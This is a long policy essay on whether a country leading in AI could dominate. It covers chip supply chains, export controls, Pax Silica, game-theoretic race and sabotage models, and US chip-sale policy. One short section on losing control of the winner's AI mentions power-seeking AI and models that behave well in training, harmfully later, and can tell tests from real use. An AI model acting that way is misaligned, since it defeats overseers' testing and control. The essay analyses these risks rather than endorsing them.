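Neither side got all it wanted, but the government that had tried to take control made concessions before it could arrange another supply. The United States did the same over magnets twice, after about ten weeks in the spring and three weeks in the autumn. Both periods are short even compared with a one-year takeoff. A leader close to superintelligence might accept idle car plants for longer, since it would have more to gain by holding out.

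### Dutch and Japanese alignment with American controls

The United States has also used its position in the supply chain to influence its allies. In October 2022 it restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. They agreed in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September.

Both countries gave up sales to a large customer, which suggests that they are unlikely to break with the United States without a strong reason. Washington had some leverage because their machines contain American parts and because it helps defend them. But they also shared some of its worries about the Chinese military, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would obey in a dispute where their interests differed from Washington's.

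Governments were slow to align their export controls, and the rules left out many chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, partly because Chinese companies bought what they could before further limits arrived. A leading AI power that expected to be cut off could stock up in the same way, so suppliers who wanted to stop it would have to act quickly and together.

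### Stockpiles and progress without new chips

A leading AI power that loses its suppliers keeps the chips it already has. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times China's cluster performance in 2025. If nobody could sell new chips to the United States while China's computing power doubled every year, China would need about two years and four months to catch up. If a war in Taiwan cut most of the world off from new chips at once, the American advantage would last longer, because other countries would lose new supplies too.

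During that time, better software could still improve AI. In the earlier table of software doublings, which assumed a fixed stock of chips, efficiency rose 32-fold in two years if research returns, r, were 1.2, but took more than 15 years to rise that much if r were 0.5. A software explosion would therefore free the leader from its chip suppliers for long enough to matter only if it were strong.

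The premise about inputs is easier to defend for the most abrupt scenarios. The hacking attack Aschenbrenner describes would need existing chips, electricity and clever software, but no new magnets or factories. Satellites, interceptors or robot factories would need all the imports in the first table and more. The military studies suggest that disarming a nuclear power would require such hardware.

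Some inputs are easier to stockpile than others. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, not counting what is in imported chips. At $1,000 a kilogram, a ten-year supply would cost about $200 million, which is trivial compared with AI spending. Photoresist is much harder to store because it spoils within months to about a year. A chipmaker can keep spare parts for an EUV machine, but it also relies on ASML's engineers to keep the machine running.

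Chips are awkward to stockpile because they lose value as better ones come out, and because companies want to use them at once. In practice, the stockpile is the data centres already running, so the leader builds it up by spending heavily before takeoff.

### Davidson's reply to the self-sufficiency objection

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that no country could make advanced chips alone without a huge short-term loss. The United States might have to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could produce more chips. He still isn't convinced that this would stop a country with more than half of world output from outgrowing the rest.

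Davidson imagines that the United States stops trading and that output everywhere temporarily falls to a third. The United States would still produce more than half of the total and could then outgrow other countries. Because it could survive a break in trade, it could also negotiate a deal that avoided the loss and left it free to pull ahead. Or it could reduce its ties gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. He finds this last option especially plausible.

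Much depends on how soon the country would recover. After a threefold fall, output must double about 1.6 times to return to its old level. That takes 37 years at 3 percent annual growth, 19 months if output doubles every year, and seven weeks if it doubles every month. Davidson's argument is reasonable for a country already growing at either of the two faster rates, but the country may need the missing chips and machines to grow that fast.

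His example also assumes that every country suffers equally. But if a dominant country cut itself off, the others could still trade with one another, so they might lose less. Suppose the United States had 55 percent of world output and lost two thirds of its own output, while everyone else lost one third of theirs. Its share would drop to about 38 percent, below the level it needs. If it had started with 70 percent, it would still have about 54 percent and could carry on. A country with a narrow majority of world output is therefore in a weak position to threaten to cut off trade.

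Suppliers have the most leverage before any of this happens. At that stage the United States has about a quarter of world output, no robots that could rebuild ASML's factory, and developers who need more chips every month. In Sytsma's simulation, a follower's leverage also declines as its gap with the leader grows. By the time the leader's dominance is obvious, suppliers may already have sold it what it needs.

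Davidson's reply is stronger if the leader is a coalition. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany together control nearly every difficult step in making a chip. They depend on China mainly for minerals, which they could stockpile or produce themselves within about a decade. The premise about inputs is quite plausible for such a group, but for the United States alone it is plausible only if its partners keep cooperating or if takeoff is so fast that existing chips are enough.

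### Pax Silica

The United States is trying to organise such a coalition through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. The initiative covers minerals, energy and manufacturing as well as chips. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven original signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

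On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology.

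That list omits the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, the homes of ASML, Zeiss and TSMC. The European Union signed the original declaration as a bloc, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes Taiwan as a guest of the alliance. These countries may well cooperate in practice, but the newest agreement includes only the main sources of memory and photoresist, not those of EUV machines or advanced processors.

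The funding is also small. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, about the price of one EUV machine. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. It hopes private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add far more. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) notes that Pax Silica is not the first attempt at such a coalition.

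Membership has met domestic opposition in some countries. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports large demonstrations in the Philippines against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. China objects for other reasons. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an exclusive circle that is blockading the AI supply chain.

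Pax Silica could make supplies more secure in the 2030s by paying for mines and factories outside China. If a takeoff happens in the next two or three years, it can do little to protect supplies except give governments a forum to settle disputes before anyone stops a shipment.

### Joint bargaining by suppliers

Suppliers could use such a group to make demands of the United States as well as to help it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some in India see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. More broadly, Segal writes that middle powers, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states, hope to become strong in some part of the AI stack so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing.

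Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers negotiate from weakness when each deals alone with a great power. Applied to AI, his advice would mean that the countries supplying machines, memory and materials should agree on common terms. They might ask for guaranteed access to the best American models, or for safety tests and limits on how fast developers automate their own research.

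ASML alone could stop the expansion of advanced chipmaking, so a coalition would not need many members to cause a shortage. Acting together would instead protect the suppliers from retaliation. If the Netherlands acted alone, Washington could punish it by withholding American parts, but punishing five suppliers at once would be harder. Joint terms would also keep Washington from playing Samsung and SK Hynix off against each other.

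Either demand would weaken the argument for a decisive lead. Guaranteed access would spread the leader's AI to other countries and shorten its lead over them, and limits on automated research would slow the takeoff that was supposed to make the lead valuable.

Supplier countries would find it hard to use their leverage. About three quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all rely on American military support. Companies would also have to give up very profitable orders during an AI boom. A government would take these risks to prevent a danger that many economists and officials still doubt, but if it waited until the danger was plain, it might have lost most of its leverage.

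So far the United States has made more of the requests. It persuaded nearly three dozen countries to sign an AI statement that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of supplier countries jointly demanding safety terms. Segal warns that middle powers may never catch up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, which is a reason for them to settle their terms early.

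### When selling AI abroad buys supply

None of this shows that the leader needs a large share of the world market for AI. It has to be a good customer so that ASML will sell it machines and TSMC will sell it chips, but the money can come from sales at home, investors or taxes. A country could be the world's biggest buyer of chips without having any foreign AI customers.

Selling AI abroad helps secure supplies when the supplier wants the AI itself and cannot get anything as good elsewhere. South Korea is a likely example. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and companies, including Samsung and SK Group, whose factories make the memory for those processors. South Korean companies that rely on Nvidia's chips have another reason to keep supplying memory, though neither side presented the deal as barter. The United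 Arab Emirates offers energy and capital and wants American chips in return.

The few countries that matter for this purpose are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, which together have about 300 million people, less than 4 percent of the world's population. An American AI industry that served only those five and the United States could have a fairly secure supply of chips despite a small share of the world's users. An industry with most of the users in Africa, Latin America and South Asia would score higher on Krishnan's count of tokens. It would not get any more EUV machines as a result, though it might gain access to mines.

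Sales of this kind can hurt the leader more than they help it. When the United States let China, its main rival, buy the H20 chip again, the United States got magnets it could have stockpiled earlier, and China got computing power for AI research.

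## Game models of how rivals would respond

The argument's fifth premise is that rivals cannot stop the leader in time. They might race harder, steal its models, sabotage its data centres, go to war or offer a deal. Nobody has seen such a contest, so researchers study it with game theory, which works out each side's best choice given what the other might do. They also run exercises in which people play the governments.

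This premise is in tension with the premise that a lead brings power, because the more decisive a lead would be, the more a rival should be willing to risk to prevent it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual case for racing and argue that it defeats itself. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. China would then have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States built it. It might use hackers or conventional missiles, gambling that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war.

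Better security would not solve this problem. If China can steal the research, it keeps up, and if it can't, an attack becomes more attractive. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them:

- China might not realise what is at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The United States might hide its project, but the construction, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably give it away.
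- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

The first point is hasty, since a government might race because it expected China to start taking superintelligence seriously later. China's disbelief may be the leading country's best protection. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They add that this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

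Katzke and Futerman's other two dangers would remain even if China did nothing. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the country that built it, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to learn to control it. If people did keep control, whichever company, official or agency commanded the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won a race meant to protect democracy.

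People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. Their payoff table doesn't match this description, apparently because two numbers are in each other's place. If they are swapped, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

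With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even poor verification could provide that much confidence. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the government would need better than even odds. So the case for easy cooperation depends on a race being much worse than mutual restraint, as well as on the type of game.

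### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to produce a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country would threaten to disrupt any foreign AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. The disruption would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. One proposed red line is using thousands of AIs to do AI research without people.

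*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, doubts that anyone could enforce this red line. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could automate a little more each month without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. Setting the line earlier is also difficult, because models that get better at ordinary programming usually get better at AI research too.

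Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive. Minor sabotage could also serve as a warning. The reply is persuasive if automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a takeoff lasting weeks would leave little time for warnings.

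A rival also has to know what is happening inside the data centres. MIRI points out that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make countries accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists while being weak enough for rival governments to see in. Locking down American labs, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would protect the United States' lead but make this standoff less stable.

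It is also uncertain how much damage sabotage would do. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Missiles might do more damage, but they would invite retaliation, and even a cyberattack might. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

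Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and that their owners would lose time and money protecting them. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A six-month delay could wipe out most or all of the American lead if China kept working at full speed.

Mutual sabotage could lengthen the leader's lead in time. Suppose the follower is six months behind and attacks slow both sides to half speed. The difference in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level.

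In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

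But the leader could lose valuable time without backing down. On Delaney's figures, the chance of a six-month delay from attacks is 42 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that the fifth premise could easily be false even if the United States never agreed to stop.

### A model in which pausing can be rational

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that wins the race safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if the winner takes all. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C, where C is the cost of catastrophe. A state's expected payoff is:

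Chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here, s is the state's own chance of keeping control if it wins, and r is its rival's. This chance is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed.

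If two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. The payoffs below, which follow from the formula, show how the best choice changes as catastrophe becomes more harmful.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
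| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

C is how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, divided by how much better victory is than defeat. When C is 1, both states race, although both would be better off pausing. Once C reaches about 1.6, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. It does best to pause against a rival that races only if C is at least about 8.9.

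Between those values, each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. A state should pause if it puts that chance above about 20 percent when C is 5, or above about 79 percent when C is 2. A government that thinks catastrophe is only moderately worse than defeat would therefore want much stronger verification before agreeing to pause.

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible situations strategic worlds. The rows of the table illustrate three of them: Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The fourth, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. For example, suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the follower still races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

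The word "moratorium" is a little misleading, because one state still wins after both pause. The model describes a slower and safer race rather than a permanent ban. It also leaves out sabotage and war, the responses that matter most to Katzke and Futerman. It mainly shows that a race need not be inevitable, but nobody has measured C, so we can't tell from it whether a race is inevitable in our world.

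Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing expert warnings, polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. But a government can found a safety institute and still want to win the race. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

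*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the decision to deploy AGI doesn't depend at all on how costly a disaster would be. It contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 1 and π is one half, the prize must be worth 102 when D is 100, and 202 when D is 200. Fear of retaliation therefore deters an attack. In the AGI race, a country that waits does not make catastrophe any less likely, so the fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to wait.

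The two models differ over whether restraint by one side makes everyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' example of equally matched states, pausing while the rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, because the careful state might still win. That small reduction is why C has to be so high before a state will pause alone. An agreement that also stops the rival removes the risk from racing altogether. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

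### What people do when they play the race

Equations leave out misunderstandings, domestic politics and moves nobody thought of. In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and respond to one another's decisions, while a facilitator works out the consequences. Some exercises start from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI progresses very fast.

A MIRI essay reports that in two exercises, *AI 2027* and Superintelligence Rising, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop development altogether, but acknowledges that the sample is small. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

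The outcomes differ, but the rivals did not accept defeat in either case. This makes it less plausible that a leader could plan only for its own research and industry. However, the facilitator largely determines how well sabotage works in an exercise, so the games are poor evidence that real attacks would only cause delays. The players also know that nobody will die if they start a war. Exercises are better at revealing responses that planners have overlooked than at estimating how likely each response is.

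### If nobody controls the winner's AI

The first country to build superintelligence might fail to control it, and then no country would win. Rendall and colleagues consider this the newest danger of an AI race, since earlier arms races already carried the risks of war and of losing to a rival. An AI could follow its instructions in a way its designers didn't intend, or learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and harmful behaviour later. Tests may miss the problem because frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use.

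In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They did not necessarily expect it to defeat humanity, but even a modest risk of that matters to the argument about market share. If the risk is 15 percent, Roussel and colleagues' figure, a country certain to win by racing would have only an 85 percent chance of benefiting from its victory.

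Aschenbrenner replies that a two-year lead would leave room for a six-month stop to improve safety. A stop that long would use up most or all of today's lead. This is a good reason to prefer a long lead to a short one if a race is going to happen anyway.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, because the leader would have to want to use its lead for safety and China would have to refrain from attacking before then. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that the second condition is especially hard to meet, since a lead long enough for a six-month stop is also the kind most likely to convince a rival that it can't catch up. The leader could reduce that fear by letting the rival verify what it was doing, but it would have to give up some secrecy.

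Much also depends on whether the United States and China are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If neither government is fully committed to a race, talk of one could start it.

### How trade and adoption could change a rival's choice

Trade could make losing less frightening. In Roussel and colleagues' model, W is smaller if the benefits of superintelligence spill over to the loser. In the example of equal states, reducing W from 1 to 0.5 means that pausing is the best response to a pausing rival when C is at least about 0.3, down from 1.6. If the rival races, the threshold falls from about 8.9 to 3.9. A country that expected to share in the gains would have less reason to race, and probably less reason to attack.

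China would have to believe that the sharing would continue. Delaney notes that even a dominant United States might leave China alone because it would lose gains from trade in a confrontation. But those gains might look small to a country whose economy was growing explosively, and China could no longer punish the United States for breaking a promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts Washington would limit itself that much.

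Customers could also protect the leader more directly, by giving rivals more reason to avoid sabotage. If Chinese companies relied on American data centres, attacking those data centres would hurt China too. If allied hospitals, banks and armies relied on them, an attack might bring the allies into the conflict. However, allies that feared losing control of superintelligence might still want to stop the project themselves.

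Wide adoption of AI would make an arms control agreement harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the economy doesn't depend on it. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, but it wouldn't if the same data centres also served millions of customers. Inspectors would have trouble telling ordinary work from forbidden research, and a shutdown would be far more expensive.

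The number of foreign customers could affect whether rivals stop the leader, even if the revenue hardly matters. But the effect depends on who the customers are and what they would lose in an attack. A large market share in countries with no influence over Beijing or Washington would give the leader little protection.

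## Government decisions on chip sales and model access

Anyone modeling an AI race has to assume how much each government thinks superintelligence would be worth. Government decisions about who may buy chips or use an AI model are some evidence of what governments really believe, because these decisions cost companies a lot of money. But lobbying and bargaining also influence them. For example, the United States loosened its chip controls in July 2025, when it badly needed Chinese magnets.

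### American chip policy from the diffusion rule to the H200

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it would have controlled exports of the weights (trained parameters) of some models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aims as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors and giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to the best American models and large chip clusters.

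The diffusion rule was based on the assumptions that AI research would soon speed up and that a lead would last. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) also traces the rule to the belief that superintelligence was imminent and would be decisive.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Sacks complained that it made it harder for even close partners to adopt American technology. The decision did not rely on any of the argument's five premises. It makes sense if foreign customers help keep a country ahead, or if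 superintelligence is far off.

Dropping the rule also made it possible for Chinese companies to get advanced chips through their foreign units, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The rule's opponents probably didn't intend this, and it is unclear how many chips the companies got. A year later the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told exporters that they still needed licences for such sales. The guidance from BIS (2026) didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

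In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government would help with financing. The rationale for the programme depends on the value of having many customers already using American technology. It is compatible with the view that market share matters less than leading at the frontier, as long as chips are plentiful and the packages don't end up with a rival.

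In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, the government reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. China could buy the chips only for non-military use, and at most half as many as American customers did. The US government would take 25 percent of the price. Exporters also had to certify that the United States had enough supply, send every shipment to an independent testing lab, and list remote users from China and several other countries. Brookings reports that no H200s had reached China by late February, because American security reviews and Chinese import rules were still pending.

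The ban on military use implies officials accepted that AI capability can become military power. But a government that expected superintelligence within two years would hardly let its main rival buy half as many of these chips as its own companies. The ban would also do little to prevent what people who expect an intelligence explosion fear most, since a commercial lab could build superintelligence without working for an army.

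### The dispute over chip sales

Amodei spoke earlier the same afternoon at the September 2025 conference where Krishnan named market share as the metric. He argued that selling American chips to China is self-defeating even for someone who wants market share, because Chinese developers use the chips, including older ones, to build better models that compete with American ones. Krishnan counters that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress.

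Krishnan's argument works if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought from Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's computing power, though they might force Huawei to lower its prices. The Chinese government can also protect Huawei. Axios reported that Beijing had just told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. That order gives Krishnan some support, because Beijing would have less reason to block the purchases if they did Huawei no harm, but it also means the sales can hurt Huawei only as much as Beijing allows.

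Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended the sales in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. (He resigned that November, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).) Transformer reports that Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia profits from this policy, but Sacks, who doesn't sell chips, makes a similar case. He thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to develop its own. However, according to Brookings, China attached conditions to the imports so that its push for self-reliance would continue. Selling chips to China thus seems unlikely to stop it from making its own.

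Much also depends on whether Nvidia could have sold the same chips in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia can make 1 million chips a year, that American companies would buy all of them, and that Chinese factories make the equivalent of 100,000. China then buys as many as the January rule allows, at the price American customers pay. In the last column, Nvidia has enough spare capacity to supply China without selling fewer chips to American buyers.

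| | No sales to China | Fixed supply | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips for American buyers | 1,000,000 | 667,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia chips for China | 0 | 333,000 | 500,000 |
| Chinese-made equivalent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| American advantage in new compute | 10 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Nvidia's revenue after the government's cut | 100 | 92 | 138 |

If chip supply is fixed, each chip sold to China is one fewer for an American buyer. The United States loses most of its compute advantage, and Nvidia earns less because the government takes a quarter of the price of chips sold to China. Chinese customers would have to pay a third more than American ones for Nvidia to break even. If there is spare capacity, the sales involve a trade-off, because Nvidia earns 38 percent more. Even then, American AI developers benefit from that extra revenue only if Nvidia uses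 it to make better or cheaper chips.

The requirement to certify sufficient American supply seems designed to rule out the fixed-supply case. But American companies could have all the H200s they want and still be short of newer chips, which Nvidia might have made with the factory capacity and memory it used for H200s.

Zvi argued in May 2025 that officials were confusing revenue from making chips with control of computing power, and giving up American advantages for "some temporary market share". He also rejected the argument that the export controls should be lifted because Chinese companies had stayed close behind despite them. That argument assumes the companies would advance no faster without the controls.

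Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that Zvi was telling people how to win a race that Zvi didn't want anyone to run. Ngo thought this could undermine international cooperation, and saw no reason to correct opponents who were hurting their own chances. Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that Zvi was only addressing people who want to win. Orthonormal added that Zvi's own view that nobody should build superintelligence soon supports the same chip restrictions.

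The reply shows that Zvi's position is consistent, but it doesn't fully answer Ngo. A reader who is persuaded to support chip restrictions because they help win the race may also support a crash programme to build superintelligence, which Zvi would oppose.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, tried to clarify such disputes in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They asked whether AI would reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether followers could easily catch up, and whether China was racing to the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds.

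| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten export controls as far as possible |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and give allies secure access |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier and prepare defences against AI attacks |
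| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead and spread American systems |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Push adoption at home and abroad while keeping export controls |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to spread safe systems |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Make spreading American AI central to foreign policy |
| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Compete over adoption, as with 5G |

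The argument that market share is irrelevant fits Worlds 1 and 2 best. In Worlds 3 and 4, superintelligence is possible but followers soon have it too, so someone can expect superintelligence and still doubt that the first country to build it will dominate. Even in World 2, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to share AI with its allies, because other countries would be uneasy about so much power in one place.

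They advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, then look for reversible policies that also work in the others. By that standard, selling to allies looks better than selling to China. Supplying allies has some value in nearly every world, while selling chips to China could do serious harm in World 1. The United States also cannot take back chips it has sold. If it waits, it can still start selling next year, although some customers may have switched to Huawei by then.

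One world in the table can turn into another. Export controls can make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, which could quickly turn World 2 into World 1. Sullivan is not a neutral judge of chip policy. He served in the administration that imposed the controls, and he told The New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts".

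### The Brookings reply and the plateau premise

A month later, Brookings used the same framework to defend the H200 decision. It argued that simply making models bigger no longer produced breakthroughs, that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future progress would come from useful applications. If superintelligence wasn't close, it said, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave that market to increasingly capable Chinese chips.

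The conclusion follows reasonably well from the premise, but later results undermined the premise by showing that progress had not plateaued. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the government enough to prompt an executive order in June 2026, and by the end of November AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved that VP ≠ VNP. These results don't prove that superintelligence is near, so someone with other reasons to doubt it could still accept the rest of the case. The point about similar models has held up better, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones.

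Brookings may also have understated how certain its premise needs to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gains 1 unit from selling chips to China if AI levels off, and loses 10 units if superintelligence is near and hard to copy. The sales are then a mistake if the second case is more than about 9 percent likely. To support them on these numbers, a government would have to be fairly sure that either superintelligence isn't near or followers could easily catch up.

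### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms. He said Moonshot had probably trained its models on the chips and had also distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

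A rule that took effect on November 19 aims to stop this kind of access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than are in the clusters that train frontier models. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into small ones.

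Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, a year and a half after the administration stopped enforcing it.

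The new rule relies on the premise that a lead can last, or at least that denying a rival computing power can lengthen it, but it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the chips abroad, and it repeats the aim of promoting American technology around the world. The administration evidently still wants foreign customers, but it no longer considers every customer beneficial.

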